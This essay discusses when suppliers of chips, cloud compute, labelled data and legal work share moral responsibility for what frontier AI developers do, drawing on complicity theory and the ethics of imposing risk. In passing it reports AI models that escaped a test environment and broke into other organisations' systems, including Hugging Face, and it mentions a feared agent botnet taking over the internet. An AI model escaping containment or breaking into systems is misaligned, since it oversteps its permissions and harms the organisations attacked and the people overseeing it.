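# What Suppliers to Frontier AI Developers Owe: Complicity, Customer Checks and Export Controls

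## Who supplies frontier AI developers, and with what?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their suppliers sell them chips, computing services, labelled data, business advice and legal work. Developers spend most of this money on compute, the computing power used to train a model and later run it for users. They rent much of it from cloud providers, companies that own data centres and rent out the machines inside. Laws often call renting out computing power in this way "infrastructure as a service", or IaaS.

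Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) drew a large public map of these relationships in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, using more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blogs. They call one organisation upstream of another if the first provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. They drew the map partly because responsibility fragments when many organisations produce a system together.

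### One training run, from chip to release

The chips used in a training run are designed years earlier, usually by Nvidia. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia sells the chips to server makers and cloud providers as well as to developers, so the company that trains a model on them may be two contracts away from Nvidia.

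Suppliers publish little about what they can observe of a customer's work, so outsiders have to infer much of it from what each one sells. Nvidia knows how many chips went to each direct buyer, and its engineers help large customers tune their software. This gives it a fair idea of a project's size but no routine view of what a model is learning. It can stop a project mainly by refusing or delaying the next order, or by withholding software updates and support. Chips already in a data centre would keep running. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its products contain no kill switch. TSMC is further removed from developers and sees chip designs and production volumes. If it stopped making a chip, the shortage would arrive months later and affect every buyer of that chip, including careful developers.

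The cloud provider has a much closer view of the developer's work. It houses tens of thousands of chips, connects them so that they work as one machine, and supplies power and cooling. The developer's engineers then train the model on them for weeks or months, as software adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The provider knows who holds the account, how many chips are in use and for how long, and how much data moves in and out, so it is unlikely to miss a large training run. It is less likely to know what the model is for, because contracts and encryption generally keep its staff out of the customer's files.

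A cloud provider can also stop work that is under way. If it suspends a developer's account, training halts, and so does any released model that runs on the same machines. But developers save copies of a model during training, and one with contracts with several cloud providers can resume elsewhere. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, doesn't depend on an outside provider for them.

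Developers use labelled data mostly after the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Firms such as Scale AI and Mercor recruit people to write model answers, rank a model's responses and set tasks with a marking scheme. Unlike chip makers, these firms read the developer's instructions and so learn which abilities the developer wants and which behaviour it wants to discourage. They see only one project at a time, and sometimes do not know which model the work is for. A labelling firm can decline further work, but it cannot undo the effect of data it has already delivered, because a model keeps what it has learned even after the data is deleted.

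Advisers come in when a model is released, though some have worked with the developer from the start. Consultancies advise developers on business questions and bring finished models to other companies. In August 2026, for example, IBM was building OpenAI's models into the platform its consultants use to serve clients, according to a news report in the dataset of Cen and colleagues. OpenAI is the supplier in that deal, and IBM is a supplier to OpenAI only for any services it sells back. A consultancy in this position sees how clients use a model, which the chip maker and often the developer do not. It can stop recommending or installing the model, but its clients can then buy it elsewhere.

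Law firms negotiate developers' contracts, defend them against lawsuits and prepare their share sales. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, lists lawyers at two outside firms, Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields. In such filings one firm usually acts for the company and the other for the banks that sell the shares, so one of these two may be the banks' supplier rather than Anthropic's. Lawyers may read the frankest accounts of risk that a developer writes down, which is why they owe the client confidentiality. A firm can withdraw from a case or a deal, within professional rules, but the developer's computers keep running if it does.

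Suppliers' knowledge of a developer's work is therefore poorly matched to their power to stop it. A cloud provider can halt a training run but may not know its purpose, while a law firm that may know the purpose has no way to stop the run.

### Few sellers, several roles, shared money

How much a refusal matters depends on replaceability, the degree to which another supplier would step in. Cen and colleagues offer a rough guide by measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every participant's share. The index is 1 when one firm has the whole market and 1/*n* when *n* firms have equal shares, so its reciprocal is the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

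| Part of the chain | Companies, buyers and sellers together | Equivalent number of equal companies | Share held by the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 18.4 | 85.5% |
| Models | 1,204 | 27.6 | 84.6% |
| Data | 559 | 38.2 | 71.1% |

These figures are shares of publicly documented relationships, counted month by month. The researchers expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration. They also started their search from 36 model providers and used mainly English sources. The figures are therefore poor estimates of market power, but they can be used to compare parts of the supply chain. As expected, developers have more suppliers to choose from for data than for chips. A looser figure for cloud computing comes from David Widder, who studies AI supply chains at the University of Texas at Austin. In an interview for Marketplace's *Regulating the tangled AI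 supply chain* (2026), he put the combined share of Google, Microsoft and Amazon at about two thirds.

Sellers also depend on their buyers. *Your AI supplier's concentration risk is your risk* (Neely, 2026) cites an Nvidia quarterly filing in which three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of its financial year, or 44 percent in total. Neely also relays a claim by the investor Steve Eisman that OpenAI makes up about half of the roughly $600 billion in orders that the cloud provider Oracle has yet to fill. Eisman holds positions in the market, so his figure should be treated with caution. If it is roughly right, Oracle could hardly afford to turn OpenAI away.

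Developers are also committed to their suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, against $131 billion in hand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. A developer in that position and its cloud providers both have a strong reason to want its sales to continue.

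Several of these companies have more than one role in the supply chain. Google designs chips, rents out compute and builds frontier models. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) sorted 25 leading firms by role and placed Alphabet, Google's parent, at the frontier in all three. It placed Amazon there only as a cloud provider. Google also sells cloud services to Anthropic, and OpenAI serves its models on Google's cloud. Both compete with Google, so if it ever refused to supply one of them on safety grounds, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the motive was safety or competition.

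Money flows along the same lines as chips and compute. The documents that Cen and colleagues collected include these cases:

- Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, beginning with $1.25 billion. It is also one of Anthropic's cloud providers.
- Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with compute, had put more than $13 billion into it by April 2026. One account from that month has Microsoft keeping access to OpenAI's technology through 2032.
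- Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In February 2026 its chief executive described that sum as "never a commitment", and the press reported a deal of about $20 billion instead.
- Meta went the other way and bought into a supplier, with a deal worth about $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI in June 2025. Scale AI had prepared training data for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as for Meta.

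Widder calls these arrangements "circular spaghetti". They matter for the question of responsibility in two ways. A supplier that invests in a developer may learn far more than one that only rents to it. Microsoft, for example, has much more access to OpenAI's technology than an ordinary rental contract would give it. An investor also profits from the developer's success, in addition to what it earns from sales, which makes it harder to describe the supplier as a bystander who merely filled an order.

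### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

In September 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems, and amid an argument within the industry over whether to slow down, President Donald Trump invited its leaders to the White House. On 29 September he and six of them signed a two-page text. Five came from developers: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth was Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI; the document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company is to put in place four layers of controls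 and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems.
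3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

None of the four applies to suppliers as such. The text concerns companies "training and deploying frontier models", and every control it describes applies to a company's own models. It does not require chip makers to ask who is buying, or cloud providers to watch for dangerous training runs and stop them. The reported wording uses "customers" twice, both times for people the controls should reassure.

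Huang probably signed as a model developer, promising to look after the models Nvidia trains itself. Cen and colleagues count Nvidia among their 36 model providers. Consistent with this, the heads of Amazon, Microsoft and TSMC are not on the list, although the other signatories could not work at their present scale without those companies' products. Trump suggested a broader role for the signatories when he told reporters, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Policing its customers would be new for a chip maker. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", provides only for regular meetings to update standards. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found that nobody had announced a means of enforcement, and *Trump, Six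 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) noted that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

A second voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles, followed in December 2026. Its ten principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. This time the signatories included Microsoft as well as Nvidia. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* again describes the commitments as made by developers.

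### The supplier's own product and the customer's act

The September accord says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Under that principle, a chip maker is responsible for chips that overheat, a cloud provider for security so weak that thieves copy a customer's model, and a labelling firm for how it treats the people who do the labelling. These duties arise from the supplier's own product or conduct and don't depend on how its customers behave.

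Responsibility for another's act is different. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing before release escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. A class action against OpenAI followed. Suppose every chip involved met its specification and every data centre ran without a fault. A supplier could then share responsibility for the break-in only through OpenAI. OpenAI would be the principal (the party that commits the main wrong), and any responsibility the supplier had would be complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong.

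Some cases fall on both sides of the division. When a labelling firm writes sample cyberattacks at a developer's request, the samples are the firm's product, but they also contribute to what the model can later do. A duty to check customers before selling to them governs the seller's own conduct, but it exists only because of fear of what the customer may do.

Widder compares the AI chain with Nike, which once answered complaints about child labour by pointing to the contractors who made its shoes. The public did not accept that. But Nike was the buyer, and it chose the contractors, paid them and could have inspected them, whereas a chip maker is a seller and gives up most of its control on delivery. A cloud provider is perhaps closer to Nike's position than to the chip maker's, because it can end the service at any time during the contract. Whether and how much this difference in control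 should count depends on what responsibility, if any, a supplier bears for what the developer does.

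## When is it wrong to supply a wrongdoer?

Suppose a law requires frontier developers to run certain safety tests before training a model above a set size, and to report the results to a regulator. One developer skips the tests, trains the model anyway and reports that it passed. It rented machines from a cloud provider, bought training examples from a labelling firm and paid a law firm to draft the report. All three suppliers wanted the sale, and none wanted the law broken. This case is easier than most in AI because the developer has plainly done wrong and nobody has to guess whether harm will follow.

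Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes a supplier complicit in a customer's wrongdoing. They argue mainly over whether a helper has to share the wrongdoer's project and whether the help has to change what happens.

### Joining in

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Complicity* (2000) about cases in which many people do something terrible together but no one person makes much difference. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved about 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 crew. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave on the book, 999 aircraft would have killed just as many people. Each crew member could therefore truthfully say that he had made no difference and had no control over the outcome. If people are responsible only for what they change or control, it is hard to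 hold any of the crew responsible.

Kutz drops both conditions for people who act together. Under his Complicity Principle, a person who intentionally participates in others' wrongdoing is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). Participating requires a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something the group does together. If one friend buys the wine for a picnic and the other buys the cheese, each makes one purchase alone, but both can say "we had a picnic". In the same way, every bomber crew member at Dresden can say "we bombed the city".

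A company that only wants to sell something may still participate in this sense, since Kutz does not excuse people merely because they were doing a job. One of his examples is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may doubt the company's aims, but Kutz thinks his constant dealings with it are enough to show a participatory intention. Another example is Miriam, who has pacifist leanings but does Defense Department-funded research in a university laboratory on a technology that will probably end up in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the funder's larger project.

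Some suppliers are in much the same position as Miriam. A labelling firm that writes exercises to a developer's own marking scheme, or a cloud provider that builds a cluster of machines for one customer's training run, is doing work that makes sense only as part of that customer's project. Renting out standard machines at a list price is different, because the deal makes sense whatever the customer does with them. But even a closely involved supplier has only joined a project of training a model. To have joined a project of evading the tests, it would need some reason to suspect the evasion, as the engineer has reason to suspect the mines.

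Pauer-Studer thinks the argument about Miriam relies too heavily on psychology. Some people can deceive themselves well enough to keep their work separate in their minds from its purpose for a whole career. Kutz wants Miriam to count as a participant even if she does this. Pauer-Studer proposes instead to look at the rules and aims that make up a professional role, and to ask whether someone who accepts them can coherently call the work harmless.

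A more serious objection for suppliers comes from Lepora and Goodin (2013), who argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that Kutz confuses participating in a project, which happens from the inside, with contributing to it, which can be done from outside. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Most sales are contributions of this kind. If complicity requires joining in, a cloud provider that knows about the skipped tests and still rents out the machines may not be complicit, because it never made the project its own.

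Kutz has an answer, but it narrows his theory. He treats facilitation, which is aiding another's wrong without intending to promote it, as a separate case and groups it with environmental damage done by many unconnected people. In *Problematic Accountability*, a chapter of the same book later put online, Kutz (2010) concedes that the usual basis for the Complicity Principle is missing for individual polluters. The same seems true of a seller who stays at arm's length. Such a seller may still act wrongly, but showing why requires a different argument. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend the principle to anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm, whether or not they affect it. That would cover sellers only if selling counts as participating. Katz, writing about shoppers, finds it hard to see buying as joining in a group action, and selling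 seems no different.

### Making a difference through someone else

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, takes nearly the opposite view, that a person can be complicit in a wrong only by contributing causally to it. Principals and accomplices both change what happens, but accomplices do so through what principals do. When someone pays a hitman, the payment causes the killing, but only the hitman kills, because nobody can perform a killing by getting another person to do it. The payer's share in the wrong does not reduce the hitman's responsibility. A cloud provider could likewise be one cause of an illegal training run without making the developer any less responsible.

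In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) doubts that this distinction between killing and causing a death matters much morally. He thinks someone who asks a friend to kill an enemy, expecting a 60 percent chance that the friend will do it, is liable on the same basis as someone who builds a machine with a 60 percent chance of killing the enemy. If he is right, a supplier who culpably helps to cause a wrong is directly liable for doing so, and most cases need no special theory of accomplices.

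Either way, the help must contribute to the wrong. If the developer rents extra machines but leaves them idle throughout the training run, their owner has at most tried to assist. The owner of machines that did the training has contributed, even if they wanted only the rent, although Gardner accepts that knowledge and intention also matter.

Gardner also allows that a person can become an accomplice merely by failing to stop a wrong. He thinks everyone has reason to care about wrongdoing, whoever commits it. But people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's, so it makes sense for them to attend to their own conduct first. How far this excuses them for not stopping others depends on factors such as what they know and where they are. This is one reason to think that a supplier's control over its customer matters. If a cloud provider and a chip maker both learn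 halfway through the run that the tests were skipped, and neither acts, the cloud provider is more responsible because it could have stopped the run. In *Moore on Complicity and Causality* (2008), part of a later exchange, Gardner argues that accomplices make several types of causal contribution. This fits a supply chain in which one company sells a chip and another drafts a document.

The usual objection is that the help wasn't needed. Bazargan-Forward imagines a villain who collects money from hundreds of criminals to hire an assassin, and raises far more than the assassin costs. Removing any one donation wouldn't prevent the murder, and some of the money may never be spent. Yet the donors don't seem innocent. Gardner replies that a helper replaces a wrong that would have happened without his help with one done with it. The helper can't treat the two as cancelling out, because he is responsible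 only for the wrong he helped with.

Kutz replies that this way of counting would include people who did nothing to cause the wrong. If a murderer wears a borrowed red shirt instead of his own green one, he commits, in that sense, a different murder, but whoever lent the shirt did nothing to cause the death. Kutz seems right about the shirt, but his point matters less for suppliers than for the donors, because a supplier whose machines trained the model contributed to the training even if other machines were available. Katz similarly argues that a single purchase can help cause a wrong that would have happened without it.

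### Knowing is enough

Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin, a philosopher, were thinking of harder cases than shopping, including aid agencies working in Rwandan refugee camps that the perpetrators of the genocide controlled. They set a low bar for complicity. A person is complicit if they voluntarily contribute to another's wrong and know, or could and should have found out, both that their act contributes and that the other's act is wrong. By this standard, a supplier is complicit if it knew, or should have known, about the skipped tests, even if it wanted only the sale.

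Some philosophers object that there is no guilt without intention. Lepora and Goodin agree that some intention has to be present, and point out that it is. A donor who signs a cheque, foreseeing that the recipient will buy weapons and kill people, intends to sign the cheque. He need not intend the killing. (Courts and legislators have had to choose between the same two tests, knowledge and purpose.)

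The objection that this makes too many people complicit seems harder to answer. The developer's power company and caterers also contribute a little, and once a newspaper has reported the skipped tests, they know what they are contributing to. Lepora and Goodin reply that a complicit person has only "a case to answer", and may have a good answer. An aid agency can contribute to a wrong and still do the right thing on balance, if people would otherwise starve. They prefer this view to saying that the agency's good intentions mean it contributed to no wrong. Their reply is persuasive, but it means that showing a supplier is complicit settles very little without also showing how much blame it deserves.

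### How much blame?

Lepora and Goodin make blame a function of four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how large the contribution is and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purposes. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, writes out the arithmetic:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

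The result is blame "pro tanto", meaning as far as this act of complicity goes, before anyone weighs the good the helper also did.

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew about the wrong. If any of these is missing, responsibility is zero. Blame is then zero too, because responsibility multiplies both halves of the sum. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it. A person has a duty to find out only what they could have found out.

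Badness is a property of the wrongful act, so the person who does the worse act may be less to blame. Lepora and Goodin imagine Sam, who makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim's act is worse, but he acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame. By the same reasoning, a law firm that knows a report is false may be more to blame than the executive who signs it in good faith.

Centrality is the most exact part of the contribution factor. To measure it, Lepora and Goodin consider every way the wrongdoer might carry out the wrong, and divide the total probability of the ways that need this helper by the total probability of all the ways. They write this as pM/pN, where the help is essential in M of the N possible ways. They use the probabilities as they stood before the event, so a back-up assassin who turns out to be unnecessary still counts, because the first assassin's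 gun might have jammed.

Help also counts for more if few further choices or chance events lie between it and the wrong, if nobody can reverse it, or if the helper took part in making the plan. Help given after the wrong can count too, if it sustains a continuing practice. Lepora and Goodin's later summary, *On complicity and compromise*, adds frequency, which would distinguish a cloud provider that supplies computing power every hour of a run from a chip maker that delivered once.

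Shared purpose is also a matter of degree. A supplier who wants only the sale scores zero on it, which removes one of the two terms in the sum and leaves the other unchanged. Oddly, the formula does not multiply shared purpose by badness, so sharing the purpose of a petty fraud adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of a massacre, unless the scorer builds the difference into the scale.

The developer that skipped its tests can illustrate the formula. Suppose that, beforehand, it had a 0.5 probability of training the model with cloud provider A, 0.3 with provider B and 0.2 in its own data centre. Only the first option needs A, so A's centrality is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5. The developer then chooses A. Responsibility and contribution are scored from 0 to 1, and badness and shared purpose from 0 to 10. Training a large model illegally, using a false report as cover, scores 8 for badness.

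Nobody told provider A about the tests. But the developer asked it to bill the run as two smaller projects, each below the legal size threshold, and A's staff asked no questions. It seems fair to give A half the maximum score for responsibility.

The labelling firm worked through an intermediary that withheld the customer's name, so it could not check whether the customer had run its tests. Its responsibility is therefore zero. The formula does not require a supplier to know the customer's name, since a firm can know that an anonymous customer is breaking the law. Ten similar firms were equally likely to get the work, so the labelling firm's contribution is 0.1.

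The law firm drafted the report even though it had emails showing that no tests took place, so its responsibility is 1. There was a 0.4 probability that the developer's in-house lawyers would have drafted the report otherwise, so the firm's centrality is 0.6. The firm also shared the developer's purpose to the extent that it wrote the report to convince the regulator, and we might score that as 3.

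| Supplier | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider A | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Labelling firm | 0 | 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Law firm | 1 | 8 | 0.6 | 3 | 7.8 |

A's centrality follows from the stated probabilities, and the labelling firm scores zero because it could not have known. In a real case, someone would have to guess the probabilities too. The 8 for badness, the half marks for A and the 3 for shared purpose are all judgement calls. The 3 has the weakest basis, because nothing in the formula fixes how many points of shared purpose equal a point of badness. Using centrality alone to measure contribution was also a choice. A's machines were very close to the wrong, which should raise its score, but A could have suspended the run at any time, which should lower it.

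Small changes to the facts of the case affect blame more than small changes to the scores. If A had known everything, its blame would double to 4. If the labelling firm could have insisted on a name, and its responsibility rose to 0.2, its blame would be 0.16. If the developer had also deceived its lawyers, and they had no reason to doubt what it told them, the law firm's blame would drop from 7.8 to 0.

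The law firm's score may also be too low. The false report is part of the wrong, and a firm that knowingly writes one is arguably doing the deceiving itself. Lepora and Goodin would then call the firm a co-principal, and their formula applies only to helpers. The firm could be both a co-principal in deceiving the regulator and a contributor to the illegal training.

### "If we do not sell, someone else will"

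Provider A has a reply to all this. Had it turned the developer away, provider B or the developer's own data centre would have done the job. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. If we refuse, the customer will get the same thing elsewhere.
2. So the customer will commit the same wrong whether or not we sell.
3. A supplier is responsible for a customer's wrong only if refusing to sell would have prevented it or made it less serious.
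4. So we bear no responsibility for this wrong.
5. A company may make a profitable sale if it bears no responsibility for the harm that follows.
6. So we may sell.

The claim that the customer will get the same thing elsewhere is factual, and often weaker than it sounds. Another provider may have no spare machines for months, or may charge more, or ask about the tests. A very large customer also has few cloud providers to choose from. Even a delay can matter if the regulator is about to inspect. (What refusals have achieved in practice is a separate question.)

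Even if A has its facts right, the argument works only if a supplier answers solely for what its refusal would have prevented. Strict consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results, can accept that. Kutz rejects it for people who act together. On his view, a supplier that has joined in the project cannot excuse itself by pointing to its rivals, just as a bomber crew over Dresden could not excuse itself by pointing to the other 999 aircraft. But the Complicity Principle does not apply to a seller who stays outside the project, so neither does Kutz's objection.

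Gardner responds to an arms dealer who makes this argument. He grants that the total number of arms deals might stay the same if the dealer found other work. But the dealer must justify only his own deals. He could justify them by pointing to the rival deals they prevent only if he sold arms in order to prevent those deals, and a dealer who sells for the money did not. On this view, a supplier who wants only the sale cannot use the argument even if all its factual claims are true.

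A cloud provider could use this justification if it really took on the developer to keep it away from a laxer rival. One would then expect the provider to act accordingly, for instance by watching the training run more closely than the rival would have. For Gardner, to justify an act is to show that one did it for a sufficient reason, so two companies could make the same sale, with the same result, and only one of them be justified. It is less clear how to apply this to a company whose sales staff and board had different reasons for the same contract.

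Lepora and Goodin's formula partly supports the argument, because A's centrality falls as the developer's alternatives increase. If ten providers had been equally likely to get the contract, A's centrality would have been 0.1, and its blame 0.4 instead of 2. Its blame would stay above zero as long as some way of committing the wrong needed A. Centrality measures how likely the wrong was to involve A, not what A's refusal would achieve. Even if the developer was certain to go to B once A refused, so that A could have prevented nothing, A's centrality would still be 0.5.

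This has the awkward consequence that each supplier's blame falls as the number of willing suppliers rises, even though their willingness makes the wrong so easy to commit. Each of the ten providers could excuse itself by pointing to the other nine, and only a rule that bound all ten would remove that excuse.

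## Can a supplier be complicit in a risk that has not yet caused harm?

The developer that skipped its tests had broken a law, so its suppliers had a wrong to be complicit in. Most real developers are in a different position. They train models that no law forbids, and the catastrophe their critics fear has not happened and may never happen. A supplier to such a company is complicit only if the company already does wrong by running the risk. The argument that it does, and that its suppliers share in the wrong, has four premises:

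1. Frontier development imposes a serious risk on people who have not consented to it.
2. Imposing that risk is wrong.
3. Suppliers contribute to it.
4. They know this, or should know it.

If all four premises are true, suppliers are complicit by Lepora and Goodin's standard, which requires a voluntary and knowing contribution but not a shared purpose. Each premise has serious critics, and the head of the most important chip supplier rejects the first.

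### Is there a serious risk?

Jensen Huang told CBS in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate but said the most dire warnings had no basis in science.

Even if Huang is right about 2030, he has denied only the most extreme version of the premise. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a nearer-term fear from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be serious even without a risk of human extinction. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a small event of the same kind.

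The objection that nobody can measure the probability is harder to answer. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of societal destruction at 10 percent, but he has no earlier cases to count, and people with much the same evidence give very different numbers. These problems are equally good reasons to doubt an estimate of zero. A risk that nobody can measure can still be a reason for precautions, just as an engineer who can't say how likely a new type of dam is to burst has a reason to keep people out of the valley below it.

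People who use AI models may consent to some risk to themselves, but they can't consent for a hospital whose computers end up in the botnet. Another reply is that governments consent for their citizens. President Trump had rejected calls for more regulation of AI, saying that existing criminal and civil law was enough. An elected government's decision to leave an industry alone carries some moral weight. But the US government could consent only for Americans, and a botnet would also affect people in other countries.

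### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

Philosophers disagree about whether a drunk driver wrongs a pedestrian if he mounts the pavement and misses her by a metre, and she never finds out. Claire Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) argues that he harms her, because people have an interest in facing a lower chance of injury, whether or not the injury occurs. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) avoids calling the risk a harm and argues that the wrong lies in lost freedom. Imposing a risk is like laying traps around someone, because it leaves her fewer safe paths even if she never steps in a trap.

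Complicity requires a principal who acts wrongly, and the driver acted wrongly on all three views. They differ over whether the pedestrian has a complaint of her own, so the argument about suppliers doesn't depend on which view is right. The driver was wrong to drive because of what he had reason to believe when he set off, and his later luck doesn't change that. In the same way, a developer could act wrongly by training a model today even if no disaster follows. So a supplier can, in principle, be complicit in a risk that never causes harm.

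But sober drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent. If every such risk were wrong, nobody could drive, and hardly anyone could cook in a block of flats. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson suggests that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary driving roughly meets this condition, since most people benefit from the roads that endanger them, but drunk driving does not.

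Frontier AI might pass this test too, if the benefits are large enough and reach the people who bear the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay Downes was commenting on, Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A slower pace would also harm people who are ill now, and anyone who thinks imposing the risk is wrong has to take that harm into account.

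Yet Amodei uses these benefits to justify building AI, then argues for building it more slowly. It seems right to separate whether to build AI from how fast to build it. Cures may justify some risk, but a developer that races must also justify the risk that racing adds, and the only benefit to weigh against that added risk is getting the cures sooner. Hansson's test also takes account of fairness, which a count of lives saved and lost would leave out. The owners of a developer and its suppliers collect much of the gain from being first, while the risk falls on everyone. Premise 2 depends mainly on whether development passes the test at its present speed, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

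A second defence of developers is that a careful one is better than a careless one. Amodei writes that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, and that Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Downes repeats a remark first made about one developer pausing alone: "It would change who the front-runner is". If this defence is right, a careful developer may do nothing wrong by staying in the race, in which case its suppliers have no wrong to share in.

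The defence is respectable, but it can cover only careful developers. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had no incident as severe as OpenAI's. The defence also does little for a supplier that sells to every developer on the same terms. A chip maker that wanted to rely on it would have to favour its careful customers, for instance by filling their orders first.

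One way to judge a small chance of a vast harm is to multiply the probability by the number of deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is then as bad as the certain death of 8,000. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that such chances should be taken seriously, using the example of a nuclear reactor. Suppose each of its many components has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. An engineer who ignores chances that small will ignore every component, and with enough reactors a catastrophe will soon happen.

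Other philosophers reply that multiplying a disaster's probability by its size leads to fanaticism, because someone could demand any sacrifice by naming a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Some therefore propose ignoring probabilities below a certain threshold. But Hinton's 10 percent is far above any sensible threshold, and so is 1 percent. The problem of fanaticism arises mostly when a single supplier asks how much it can change the risk.

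### What would one refusal change?

Suppliers contribute to frontier development, because nobody can train these models without chips and power. The doubt about premise 3 is whether they contribute to the risk. The same chips also run safety tests, and investors' money also pays developers' safety researchers. If supply reduced the risk as much as it increased it, a supplier would bear little blame.

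Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that most AI labs put 80 percent of their effort into capability, while Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its own into verification (Dina 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). If these figures are right, most labs have at most a fifth of their effort left for safety. An hour of good testing may prevent more harm than four hours of training create, so the split doesn't settle whether a supplier's sales make the world safer, but it puts the burden of proof on a supplier that claims they do. Such a supplier could reserve part of its capacity for testing, or price it lower. It need not lose money by doing so, since Huang also expects the balance to flip and the compute used for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold.

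A rough sum helps with the other doubt, that one supplier makes no difference. Let *p* be the probability that frontier development causes a catastrophe. Let *s* be the share of that probability which one supplier's withdrawal would remove if nobody took its place, and *r* the fraction of the lost supply that rivals make good. Then:

reduction in risk = *p* × *s* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people, and the risk would fall by a twentieth if a large cloud provider withdrew and nobody replaced it, because safety work would have more time. Both numbers are guesses. The table uses Hinton's 10 percent and a more sceptical 1 percent for *p*.

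| Replaceability (*r*) | Fall in risk if *p* is 10% | Expected deaths avoided if *p* is 10% | Expected deaths avoided if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 200 | 5 million | 500,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 2,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 |

A labelling firm with many rivals belongs near the bottom of the table. Nvidia probably belongs nearer the top, and its *s* may be much larger than a twentieth. Critics of the "someone else will sell" argument may be surprised by how little 90 percent replaceability excuses a supplier. If the stakes are this high, the remaining tenth is still worth half a million lives. At 99 percent, the supplier has a 1-in-20,000 chance of preventing anything, and someone who ignores small probabilities might disagree with Parfit at that point.

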